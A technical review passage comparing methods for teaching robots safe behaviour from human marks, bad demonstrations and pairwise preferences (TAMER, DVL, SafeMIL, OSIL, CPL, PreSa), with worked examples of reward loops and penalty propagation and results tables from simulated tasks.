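FMR uses each mark only in the state where the reviewer made it. But the choice that leads to a violation often comes earlier, while the robot can still avoid it. Methods that turn marks into rewards or costs can correct that choice because they score each action by the total of the marks over the rest of the run. However, people rarely give praise and criticism in amounts that make sense when added up.

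### How a penalty reaches an earlier choice

Suppose a robot starts each run at a fork. One branch crosses open floor. The other is a corridor that ends at a hazard and is too narrow to turn or reverse in. A run down the corridor has three steps: the robot enters, drives along it and drives into the hazard. The robot takes the corridor in 45 of 60 recordings, and the reviewer marks the third step of each corridor run with −1.

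By the third step, the robot can only drive on, so a penalty there cannot change what it does. At the fork, where it has a choice, both actions have a mark of 0. A one-step penalty therefore leaves the probability of entering the corridor at 0.75.

A value function solves this problem. *Temporal-difference learning*, the usual way to train one, makes the value of each step match the mark on that step plus the discounted value of the next:

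$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow h(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Suppose γ is 0.99 and all values start at 0. The first pass through a corridor recording gives the third step a value of −1. The second pass gives the middle step −0.99, and the third gives the turn into the corridor −0.98. The open floor still has a value of 0, so a policy that picks the higher-valued action avoids the corridor. The robot does not have to practise, because the recordings already show which state follows which.

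An action's value can also reflect whether it leads out of danger. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes SafeQIL, which uses the task reward in states that resemble the safe demonstrations and a penalty in other states. Two actions taken in the same dangerous state get the same penalty for that step, but the one that leads back to safety has the higher value.

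Giving less weight to whole demonstrations, as SafeMIL does, also discourages the turn into the corridor, but the policy then learns less from any good driving in the same runs. A value function instead compares actions within one state, so a penalty counts against an action only if another action would have made the penalty less likely.

### Praise loops

Now suppose the robot can reach its goal in three steps, each marked +1, after which the run ends. It can also drive round a four-step loop marked +1, +1, +1 and −1, which earns a net +2 per lap. The discounted totals are

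$$V_{\text{goal}} = 1+\gamma+\gamma^2, \qquad V_{\text{loop}} = \frac{1+\gamma+\gamma^2-\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^4}$$

With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal earns a discounted total of about 3 and repeating the loop earns about 51, so a learner that maximises this total never reaches the goal. If the −1 penalises driving through a hazard, the learner also breaks the safety rule on every fourth step.

The reviewer could prevent this by criticising the last step of the loop more strongly. A mark of about −2.9 would be enough, because that step undoes three steps of progress. She could also make the goal worth about 50 instead of 1. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people make such adjustments.

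Researchers asked 39 online workers to help train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each worker saw 24 different dogs make one move each on a nine-tile grid, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats. Together, the moves covered everything a dog could do in the grid, so the researchers could add up each person's feedback along a six-step loop that followed the path and came back through the garden.

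The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20, on a scale where the largest single reward was 1. Misjudging how dogs weigh praise against scolding does not seem to explain this, since about nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

The workers fell into two groups of 17 and a small mixed group. People in one group of 17 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Those in the other praised nearly any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn praise on every step by walking back and forth. Only one person gave feedback that suited a learner trying to maximise its total reward. In a fuller analysis, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) worked out the best policy under each person's feedback. With γ = 0.99,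 that policy looped for 38 of the 39 people.

The problem shrinks when people watch one learner improve. In another experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog whose behaviour followed a script. After the dog had walked perfectly for two days of the game, 24 of them still gave positive feedback on the six-step loop, and the average was +0.67. When Ho and colleagues extended the perfect period to seven days with 41 new people, the average fell to 0.19, which they could not distinguish from zero. People still praised correct steps, but less than before.

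Adding up human marks on demonstrations is risky because marking recordings is closer to the first experiment, where almost everyone created a loop. The marks may still be sensible. Ho and colleagues argue that people use praise to signal that an action was correct, and a learner that interprets it this way can learn the right route from the same feedback.

### Looking only a short way ahead

Knox and Stone's TAMER avoids loops by not adding up future feedback. It trains a model to predict how the person would mark each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted mark. The justification is that a person who praises a move has usually thought about where it leads. At the last step of the loop, TAMER predicts a mark of −1, so it takes a different action if one has a higher predicted mark.

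TAMER in effect sets γ to 0. Knox and Stone later compared different discount factors and found that low ones worked better in tasks that end at a goal. The example suggests why. The loop is worth more than the goal only if

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 > 1$$

which happens when γ is above about 0.54. At γ = 0.5, the goal is worth 1.75 and the loop 1.73.

But a low discount factor also weakens the penalties that a value function carries back to earlier steps. With γ = 0.5, the penalty at the end of the corridor shrinks to −0.25 at the fork. Over ten steps it would shrink to about −0.001, and a robot that takes 20 steps a second covers ten steps in half a second. With γ = 0, the turn into the corridor gets no penalty, so TAMER misses it for the same reason as FMR.

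Knox and Stone also found that they could keep a long horizon by sending the learner back to the start when it reaches the goal, instead of ending the task. The learner can then keep collecting praise by repeating the task. In the example, repeated trips to the goal earn +1 on every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99, well above the loop's 51. Engineers could do the same with recordings by treating the start of another recording as the state that follows the goal. This wouldn't help if reviewers praise every step on the path, because walking back and forth would then also return 100.

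Another option is to use only bad marks. No loop can then have a positive total, but a robot that stands still in a safe place scores 0, the highest possible score. The robot therefore needs another reason to do the task, which imitation provides in the methods below.

### Dual Value Learning

Dual Value Learning (DVL) is an algorithm for learning from a fixed set of recordings with rewards. It comes from the same paper as ReCOIL, *Dual RL*. Poole and Lee put the reviewer's marks in place of the rewards to test what happens when a learner treats feedback this way. Training has three parts:

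1. One network learns Q(s, a), the value of each recorded action, by matching it to h(s, a) + γV(s′), where s′ is the next recorded state.
2. Another network learns V(s), which it sets close to the highest value among the actions recorded in that state.
3. The policy clones the recorded actions with weights of exp(k(Q − V)), where k controls how strongly the weights favour better actions.

In the corridor example, V at the fork is close to 0, which is the value of crossing the open floor. The turn into the corridor has a value of −0.98, so with k = 1 its weight is 0.38 and the robot still takes the corridor 53% of the time. With k = 10, it takes the corridor about once in 6,000 runs. DVL can therefore almost eliminate an early mistake that a one-step penalty does not affect, but only if the values are correct and k is large enough.

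Poole and Lee also gave a mark of +1 to every step in the expert set, because DVL could otherwise perform much worse. A likely reason is that the reviewer had marked only the imperfect set. Without the extra marks, every expert step counts as 0, while a praised step in an imperfect run counts as +1, so the imperfect run can get higher values.

The extra praise creates a different problem, because it makes the values favour slower routes. If every expert step earns +1 and the run ends at the goal, a 50-step route is worth 39 and a 100-step route 63, with γ = 0.99. The reviewer also praised parts of the imperfect navigation runs, which circle the goal without reaching it, so these recordings may well contain loops that earn praise. This could plausibly explain why DVL usually left more violations than FMR in Poole and Lee's tests. They conclude that DVL cannot use the feedback properly, which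 fits earlier findings that naively treating feedback as reward works poorly.

### Learning a cost from bad demonstrations

The two methods by Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran learn the task by imitation and learn a cost from a few demonstrations that someone has marked as bad, without using any praise.

To compare groups of demonstrations, SafeMIL, from November 2025, gives each group a score. This is the average total cost of its members, according to a network ĉ(s, a) that gives every step a cost between 0 and 1. With B_N for a bad group and B_U for an unlabelled one, the loss is

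$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{Score}(B_N)}}{e^{\text{Score}(B_N)} + e^{\text{Score}(B_U)}}$$

Lowering this loss can reveal which steps are risky, even though the marks are on whole runs. In the original hazard example, suppose every bad demonstration cuts through the hazard, while 75% of the unlabelled ones cut through, 20% go round and 5% turn back. Raising the cost of cutting through by 1 widens the gap between the scores by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, while raising the cost of going round by 1 narrows it by 0.20. Training therefore raises the cost of cutting through and lowers the cost of going round. Steps that are equally common in both groups don't affect the gap.

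Burnwal and colleagues use pieces of 5 or 10 steps, in groups of 128 pieces. A short piece of a bad run may be safe, but the average cost of 128 such pieces should still be higher than the average for unlabelled data. SafeMIL uses the learned cost only to weight behaviour cloning and has no value function.

The table gives each method's cost per run on six simulated tasks, minus the cost of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs. Lower is better, and a negative number means the method was safer than the reference. The preference-based method learns a reward that ranks unlabelled runs above bad ones and uses that reward to weight the cloned actions.

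| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | Preference-based | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Pressing buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was clearly the safest of the four on the speed-limited tasks and on reaching goals. The preference-based method was much safer than SafeMIL at circling and somewhat safer at pressing buttons, where SafeMIL was no better than plain cloning. The reference was a poor standard for the button task, since even cloning on mixed data had a lower cost than the reference did.

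Subtracting the reference also makes the paper's ratios hard to interpret. On the ant task, SafeMIL's score is about 30 times better than the best alternative's. But if the reference had a cost of 10, the two methods' actual costs would be 10.9 and 35.7, a ratio of about 3. The same problem applies to the median ratio of 3.7 quoted earlier.

### OSIL: cloning with a cost critic

OSIL, from February 2026, adds a value function. It first trains a cost model, c̃(s, a), by comparing single five-step pieces instead of groups. If τ_N is a piece of a bad demonstration, τ_U is a piece of an unlabelled one and C is the total discounted cost of a piece, the comparison loss is

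$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

The loss is 0.69 if both pieces have the same estimated cost, and 0.13 if the bad piece's estimated cost is 2 higher. A second, *contrastive* loss trains the network to represent steps from the same piece in similar ways, so that neighbouring steps tend to get similar costs.

Although OSIL compares pieces of behaviour, it belongs to the reward route because it uses the comparisons to learn a cost and then works with the long-run total. A *cost critic*, which is a value function for costs, learns that total by temporal-difference learning. With D_U for the unlabelled demonstrations and s₀ for a starting state, the policy's loss is

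$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}[\log \pi(a \mid s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big]$$

The first term is ordinary cloning, and the second penalises actions that the critic expects to be costly in the long run.

The cloning term takes the place of the missing reward. Burnwal and colleagues assume that the unlabelled demonstrations do the task well, even if some are unsafe. They then prove that a policy's total reward, J(π), cannot fall too far below that of the demonstrators' policy, π_U, if the two stay close:

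$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_U,\pi)}$$

Here ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any action has under π, and the divergence is the largest one in any state. The bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99 and a divergence of 0.01, it allows the total reward to fall by 20ε. OSIL also replaces the largest divergence with the average over the data, which could hide a large difference in a rarely visited state. So the proof explains why cloning is a reasonable substitute for reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will do the task well.

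In the corridor example, suppose the cost model correctly gives driving into the hazard a cost of 1. The critic then gives the turn into the corridor a cost of 0.98. If p is the probability of that turn, the loss at the fork is

$$L(p) = -0.75\ln p - 0.25\ln(1-p) + 0.98\,\alpha\,p$$

With α = 1, the loss is lowest when p is about 0.5. Lowering p to 0.05 requires an α of about 15. The penalty now acts at the right place, but it still must outweigh 45 recordings that the first term clones at full weight.

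OSIL adjusts α during training:

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{average of } \exp\!\big(Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,a_0) - Q_{\tilde c}(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)}$$

α rises when the policy's actions have a higher cost than the recorded ones and falls when they have a lower cost, which gives cloning more influence. If the policy's cost is higher by 1, for example, α is 2.7 times the base setting ᾱ. This rule compares the policy with the demonstrators and doesn't use the cost limit b from the original constrained problem. An engineer who needs a cost below a particular limit therefore has to try different values of ᾱ and measure the results, which are sensitive to this setting.

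### How OSIL performed

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the same six types of task as SafeMIL. A two-legged walker, a swimmer and a four-legged ant had to move as fast as possible within a speed limit. A simpler robot had to circle close to a boundary without crossing it, visit a series of goals, or press a series of buttons while avoiding hazards. The unlabelled set contained every recording with more than 50% of the total reward, whatever its cost. The bad set contained 50 of the highest-cost recordings that passed this threshold.

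The alternatives were plain cloning, a bad-set version of DWBC, SafeDICE and a preference-based method like the one in the SafeMIL tests. The researchers also trained a reference policy with the true rewards and costs. They ran each method with five random seeds.

OSIL was about as safe as the reference policy in both types of task, and it kept most of the reward. Averaged over all six tasks, its cost score was nearly 2.8 times better than the best alternative's, though this score again has the reference policy's cost subtracted. Most of the other methods were also safe on the walker task. SafeDICE did about as well as plain cloning on most tasks, probably because these recordings covered a range of costs, which its formula does not account for. The preference-based method came second to OSIL overall.

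These results are better evidence for estimating future costs, and for training the cost model better, than against using preferences. Both methods learn from essentially the same comparisons, in which a piece of a bad run counts as worse than a piece of an unlabelled one. The preference-based method then uses its learned reward to weight individual actions, whereas OSIL has a critic that estimates future costs. OSIL also has the contrastive loss, and removing it made policies less safe on every task except the swimmer. Burnwal and colleagues criticise preference methods for assuming that unlabelled recordings are safe, but OSIL's comparison loss relies on nearly the same assumption each time it ranks a pair. They reply that the ranking is right on average and that wrong pairs did not harm the results.

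On the circling task, OSIL became less safe as the number of bad demonstrations fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, but it was always safer than the alternatives. It also outperformed them when 20% of the bad set was randomly chosen unlabelled runs. A reviewer could therefore mislabel a fair number of whole demonstrations without making the method useless.

OSIL's need for high-reward data is a bigger limitation. Burnwal and colleagues tested a bad set of runs with high cost and low reward, and an unlabelled set that covered every level of both. Neither OSIL nor any of the alternatives learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. There are many ways to do a task badly, such as standing still or driving in the wrong direction, and a small bad set can't represent them all. OSIL would also be a poor fit for Poole and Lee's navigation data, because its first term would clone the circling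 in the imperfect runs.

### When the cost or the values are wrong

A learned cost reflects whatever distinguishes the bad demonstrations from the rest. If all the recordings of drivers running red lights came from one city, the model could give a high cost to that city's streets. Burnwal and colleagues checked their cost model against the simulator's true costs. The model recovered the total cost of a run well for the walker, the ant and the circling task, but only partly for the other three tasks. In one of those three, the swimmer, the bad runs had an average cost of 155 and the unlabelled runs 110, so the two sets did not differ much.

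An imperfect cost model did not always make the policy less safe. On the speed-limited tasks, OSIL did about as well with the learned cost as with the true one. On the circling tasks, it was less safe or less successful with the learned cost. On the goal-reaching and button-pressing tasks, its cost was low but it earned less reward, possibly because the model treated some harmless actions as risky. A more dangerous error can occur when a kind of violation is missing from the bad set, since the model is then not trained to give it a high cost.

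One way to deal with missing violations is to build more structure into the learned function. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a *barrier function* h(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. (This h is unrelated to the reviewer's marks.) A simple version of their condition is

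$$h(s') \ge (1-k)\,h(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.1, a robot at h = 1 may move to a state with h = 0.9, but from h = 0.1 it may go no lower than 0.09. It can approach the boundary only in smaller and smaller steps, so it never crosses. The researchers report that the learned function recognised unsafe states absent from the expert data, including obstacles in new positions. However, their robot learns by practising, and training treats everything the learner does as unsafe and everything the expert does as safe. This approach therefore does not transfer directly to a fixed set of mixed recordings.

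Even if the cost is correct, the critic can misjudge actions that nobody recorded. OSIL's critic learns from the target c̃(s, a) + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the *policy* would take next. If no recording shows that action, the critic has to estimate its value without data. Suppose the robot could also squeeze past a shelf at the fork, which has a true cost of 1, but the critic estimates 0. This error makes the policy favour squeezing past the shelf, and temporal-difference learning spreads the error to earlier states. Trying the action would soon reveal its true cost, but a learner that has only recordings can't try it.

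Several methods limit this. DVL computes its values only from recorded actions and clones only those actions, so guesses about other actions do not enter its training. OSIL relies on its cloning term to keep the policy close to the recordings. SafeQIL restricts the values directly. When the learner visits a state unlike the demonstrated ones, SafeQIL finds the closest demonstrated state, estimates the value of the action taken there, and adds a loss if the value in the unfamiliar state is higher. Papadopoulos and Vouros use this loss with a learner that practises and observes its task reward, so it is more a possible addition to offline methods than an existing one.

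All of these safeguards favour behaviour close to the demonstrations, which is sensible when the demonstrations are safe, but in the corridor example three-quarters of them are unsafe. A weak safeguard lets the policy choose an action whose low cost is only a guess, while a strong one can keep it going down the corridor. The 15 recordings that cross the open floor let the policy avoid the hazard without leaving the data. If all 60 recordings had taken the corridor, the critic could still learn that the corridor was dangerous, but the data would contain no other route for the policy to follow.

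## What happens when feedback is turned into pairwise preferences?

Turning feedback into pairwise preferences also involves adding up marks, but only within short segments, and training then uses only which of two segments has the higher total. This limits how much reward an agent can get by repeating a loop of praised actions. It also means that a −1 shows only that an action is worse than something else, and no longer that it is bad.

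### From marks to comparisons

Poole and Lee tested this route on their own demonstrations in four steps:

1. They cut 20,000 segments of 64 steps each from the demonstrations.
2. They gave every expert step a mark of +1, as they did for DVL, and added up the marks in each segment.
3. In each pair of segments, they counted the one with the higher total as preferred.
4. They trained a policy on these judgements with Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL).

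Comparing every segment with every other gives far more judgements than a person could make. A batch of 128 segments contains 8,128 pairs.

CPL builds on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things that people compare two at a time. If S(σ) is a score for segment σ, the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)} + e^{S(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2))}}$$

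If two segments have equal scores, each has a 0.5 chance of being preferred. If one segment's score is higher by 1, its chance rises to 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, its chance rises to 0.95. Burnwal and colleagues use the same form of preference model in OSIL to learn a cost.

### How CPL avoids a reward model

Many methods take S(σ) to be the total reward in the segment. They learn a reward function that predicts people's choices, then train a policy to maximise it. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that people don't compare behaviour this way. Suppose a robot earns a reward only at its goal, and neither of two segments reaches it. Both have a total reward of 0, yet a person would prefer the one that heads towards the goal. CPL therefore assumes that people compare the segments' total advantages under the best policy.

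The next step removes the advantages from the formula. Suppose the learner's objective includes a bonus of −α log π(a|s) at each step, which rewards it for keeping its behaviour varied. A standard result then links the best policy π* to its advantages A*:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\text{so}\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

For example, if the three actions at the hazard have long-run values of 10, 4 and 0, and α is 5, the best policy chooses them with probabilities 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09. Their advantages are −1.8, −7.8 and −11.8. All three are negative because the bonus raises the state's value above that of any single action.

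CPL puts the policy it is training in place of π*. With σ⁺ for the preferred segment and σ⁻ for the other, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\pi(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S_\pi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

CPL only has to train one network, the policy. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons that fit their assumption.

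CPL's loss reduces to the unlikelihood loss from earlier in this report, −log(1 − π(a⁻|s)), where a⁻ is the rejected action, if both segments are single steps from the same state, that state has only two actions, and α is 1.

With longer segments, CPL can penalise the earlier actions that led to a hazard, which a one-step penalty can't do. In the corridor example, a segment that covers the whole run into the hazard totals −1, while one that crosses the open floor totals 0. CPL lowers the probability of every action in the losing segment, including the turn into the corridor. With 64-step segments, it can therefore carry a penalty back by up to 63 steps without a value function.

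Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two segments, it beat earlier methods on five of them. When learning from images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had less than a quarter as many parameters as a method that learned a reward and values, which took 16.5 hours. But the researchers generated the comparisons from an expert agent's values, so the comparisons fitted CPL's assumption by design.

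When people made the comparisons, CPL scored 109 against 89 for the reward-learning method on one set of hopper data, but 48 against 72 on one set of walker data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walker comparisons don't fit the advantage assumption, because one person made them all using a pre-planned rule. Adding up safety marks is also a fixed rule, so Poole and Lee's comparisons may have the same problem.

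### The less unsafe segment wins

The conversion keeps the order of two totals and discards everything else, as these four pairs show:

| First total | Second total | Preferred | Does the preferred segment contain bad marks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +9 (nine good marks) | +4 (four good marks) | First | No |
| 0 (no marks) | −9 (nine bad marks) | First | No |
| −4 (four bad marks) | −9 (nine bad marks) | First | Yes |
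| +6 (ten good marks, four bad) | 0 (no marks) | First | Yes |

The first and third pairs give CPL the same training signal. In the fourth pair, praise for one part of a run offsets a violation in another, so an unsafe segment is preferred to one with no violations.

The effect on training depends on what else is in the data. Suppose all segments start with about the same score under the policy, so every comparison has about the same strength. Training then makes a segment's actions more likely if the segment wins more comparisons than it loses, which means its total is above the median. If 75% of the segments are unsafe and no two totals are equal, a third of the unsafe segments are above the median, and training will at first make the behaviour in those segments more likely.

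Poole and Lee's set-up partly protects against this. They repeated the expert demonstrations until the expert and imperfect sets were about the same size, so roughly half the segments should be from experts. A 64-step expert segment has a total of +64, which puts most of the imperfect segments below the median. Poole and Lee report that CPL could do much worse without the extra +1 marks. With them, it nearly matched FMR on the swimmer and hopper tasks but left more violations on the other three.

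The result also depends on which behaviours are compared in the same situation. Suppose a policy goes round a hazard with probability 0.20, clips its corner with probability 0.25 and drives through the middle with probability 0.55. If the data compare only the two unsafe actions, training raises the network's score for clipping the corner and lowers its score for driving through the middle. Moving each score by 2 changes the probabilities to 0.09, 0.87 and 0.04. The robot now usually commits the milder violation, but its total chance of a violation has risen from 0.80 to 0.91. Comparisons in which going round is preferred to both unsafe actions would correct this.

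*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) reports a similar problem with sets of comparisons from different users. When each set was small, training could treat the less unsafe of two unsafe runs as preferred behaviour. Larger sets helped because each run was more likely to be compared with a safe one from the same user. Reducing the number of sets made the learned behaviour less safe but only mildly affected task performance. A learner trained on comparisons may therefore do its task well but still need more comparisons before it is safe.

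### What a total and a pair leave open

A total also doesn't show which step was unsafe. If one step in a 64-step segment has a bad mark and the segment loses a comparison, CPL penalises all 64 actions equally, because Poole and Lee use a discount factor of 1. The penalties on harmless actions can average out over many segments, because those actions appear in both winning and losing segments, while the unsafe action appears mostly in losing ones. But they don't average out when a harmless action nearly always accompanies the violation. For example, if the robot usually slows down before cutting a corner, CPL may also teach it not to slow down.

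Pairwise losses also don't limit the probability of actions that appear in no comparison. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, where people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the lowest possible loss, but so does one with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The comparisons determine only the ratio between the first two probabilities, so the policy can choose the third action most of the time. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to pairwise losses for robots with continuous actions. Its method uses corrections to define a set of acceptable actions and trains the policy to choose from that set.

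To fix this, CPL multiplies the losing segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. The loss now falls if both segments become more likely by the same amount, so training favours recorded actions over unrecorded ones. With α = 1 and λ = 0.85 (the λ Poole and Lee chose), the loss in the three-action example is 0.75 for the first policy and 0.88 for the second, whereas without λ it is 0.69 for both.

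This works well when the recorded actions are acceptable. But if every recorded action at some hazard is unsafe, λ favours those actions over a safe one that nobody demonstrated.

### Are comparisons more reliable than marks?

A common argument for preferences is that people find comparing easier than scoring. Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, saying that people struggle to give precise and consistent scores. The gesture study described earlier supports this, though only for judgements of taste.

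The argument applies only when people make the comparisons themselves, because comparisons computed from marks can't contain more information than the marks do.

Adding up marks does reduce some kinds of error, though. Suppose one segment has ten unsafe steps and another has ten safe ones, and the reviewer marks each step correctly with probability 0.8. If her errors are independent, the safe segment will have the higher total about 99.7% of the time. Late key presses also cause fewer errors. At 20 steps a second, a 64-step segment lasts 3.2 seconds, so a press that comes 0.3 seconds late still falls in the right segment about 90% of the time. Segments might therefore work better than single steps when a reviewer presses the right key at slightly the wrong time. Using segments doesn't help if the reviewer has misunderstood where the hazard is.

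Comparisons can also cancel differences in strictness between reviewers. If a strict reviewer presses "bad" twice wherever a lenient one presses it once, both will still put the segments in the same order. This works only if the same person marked both segments in a pair. A segment that a lenient reviewer scored −4 could contain worse driving than one that a strict reviewer scored −9, and comparing the totals would then rank them in the wrong order.

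Adding a constant to both scores in the Bradley–Terry formula leaves the preference probability unchanged. This is useful when the constant reflects a reviewer's harshness, but the constant also cancels when it reflects the fact that both segments are unsafe, which removes information that matters for safety.

### Choosing pairs with a safe side

Engineers can avoid rewarding the lesser violation by choosing pairs in which one segment is safe. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) suggest ranking all behaviour that people have marked good above all behaviour marked bad, with no ranking within either group. The segment with a total of −4 would then rank below every good segment and would not be compared with the one at −9. They have not tested this conversion.

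Brown and colleagues tested a related method, LEOPARD, which learns a reward from comparisons and from good and bad demonstrations. LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above the learner's own attempts and bad ones below them, then trains the learner with the resulting reward. Ranking bad demonstrations below the learner's attempts is risky early in training, when the learner may be just as bad. In a task where the learner can walk off a cliff, they therefore ranked the bad demonstrations only against the good ones.

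That cliff task was the only one of four in which combining comparisons, good demonstrations and bad demonstrations scored highest. Good demonstrations alone did best in two of the others, and good demonstrations with comparisons did best in the fourth. The tests measured reward without counting violations separately, so they provide little evidence about safety.

Choosing pairs this way requires someone to label which segments are safe. The policy can learn directly from those labels, and comparisons can be used to judge how well the robot did its task, a purpose they are better suited to.

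### PreSa: comparisons for the task, labels for safety

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses this division in a method called PreSa. For each pair of segments, a person says which did the task better and separately labels each segment safe (y = +1) or unsafe (y = −1). Both segments in a pair can therefore be labelled unsafe, whichever did the task better.

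PreSa first clones all the segments to get a reference policy, π_ref. It then measures how much more likely the policy in training makes a segment than the reference does:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The loss for task quality is CPL's, with this measure as the score:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \frac{e^{\alpha G(\sigma^+)}}{e^{\alpha G(\sigma^+)} + e^{\alpha G(\sigma^-)}}$$

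For safety, PreSa treats the policy as a classifier. If z is the average of βG over the segments, where β is a scale setting, the probability the policy assigns to a segment's label is

$$p(y \mid \sigma) = \text{sigmoid}\big(y\,(\beta G(\sigma) - z)\big)$$

and the safety loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(1 - p(y \mid \sigma))\big]$$

The weights w(y) keep the more common label from dominating. Lowering this loss makes safe segments more likely than average and unsafe ones less likely. Because the sigmoid flattens at both ends, the push against an unsafe segment fades once that segment is unlikely, unlike the push from a negative weight.

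PreSa turns the safety loss into a constraint:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[L_{\text{pref}}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[p(y \mid \sigma)] \ge \delta$$

The threshold δ is 0.90 or 0.95 in the main experiments. To solve the problem, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{pref}}] + \nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(\delta - p(y \mid \sigma))\big]$$

and adjusts the multiplier ν as it goes. ν grows while the policy matches the labels too poorly, which gives safety more influence, and shrinks once it matches them well enough.

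This restores the absolute judgement that comparisons discard, but a label on a segment still doesn't show which step was unsafe. An unsafe segment's label gets a probability of 0.95 when βG − z is about −2.94. With β = 1, z = 0 and no discounting, a policy could reach that value by making one dangerous action 19 times less likely. It could also make each of 64 actions about 4.5% less likely, which might barely change what the robot does.

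Gong and colleagues also prove that a policy's performance on the labelled segments will be close to its performance on new ones, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N segments. They conclude that a policy that performs well on the labelled segments will probably stay safe in use. But the proof covers new segments from the same source as the data, not those the trained policy produces.

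### How PreSa performed

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on 38 simulated tasks from three collections. In the SafetyGym and BulletGym tasks, robots have to avoid hazards or keep within speed limits, and the MetaDrive tasks involve driving. A program generated 10,000 comparisons per task from the true rewards and labelled each segment using the true costs. A segment counted as safe if its cost was within its share of the limit for a whole run, in proportion to its length. With a limit of 20 for a 200-step run, for example, the share for a 64-step segment would be 6.4, so a segment with a cost of 6 would count as safe despite containing violations.

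The main alternative, an adaptation of Safe RLHF, learned a reward and a cost from the feedback, then trained a policy on them. A second alternative cloned only the segments labelled safe, and a third labelled a segment good only if it was both safe and preferred. The researchers also cloned only the whole runs that were safe according to the true costs. Each cell in the table gives average reward, then average cost, where a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. The last column instead counts the tasks with an average cost of 1 or less in the paper's full results.

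| Method | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8 tasks) | MetaDrive (9 tasks) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a reward and a cost | 0.32, 1.70 | 0.59, 1.49 | 0.37, 1.25 | 12 |
| Clone safe segments | 0.38, 1.34 | 0.53, 2.11 | 0.10, 0.17 | 21 |
| One combined label | 0.03, 1.22 | 0.23, 1.27 | 0.00, 0.09 | 28 |
| PreSa | 0.25, 1.23 | 0.41, 0.81 | 0.32, 0.51 | 31 |
| Clone safe runs, using true costs | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 |

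PreSa was much safer than first learning a reward and a cost, but earned less reward in all three collections. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the learned reward and cost, which build up over long tasks. Training on the combined label also kept costs low on most tasks, but the resulting policies often did almost nothing useful.

PreSa's average cost on SafetyGym was above the limit. The paper's main table shows 0.78, but the table covers only 10 of the 21 tasks. PreSa's worst result was on the hopper task, where its cost was 5.89, compared with 0.64 for cloning the safe segments.

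Cloning whole safe runs achieved higher reward and lower cost than PreSa on SafetyGym, and higher reward at almost the same cost on BulletGym. It had the advantage of exact costs for entire runs, but its results are still a reason to try simple filtering first when whole runs have reliable safety labels. Cloning safe *segments* was less safe on average on both benchmarks, perhaps because a segment can be safe in itself and still lead towards a hazard.

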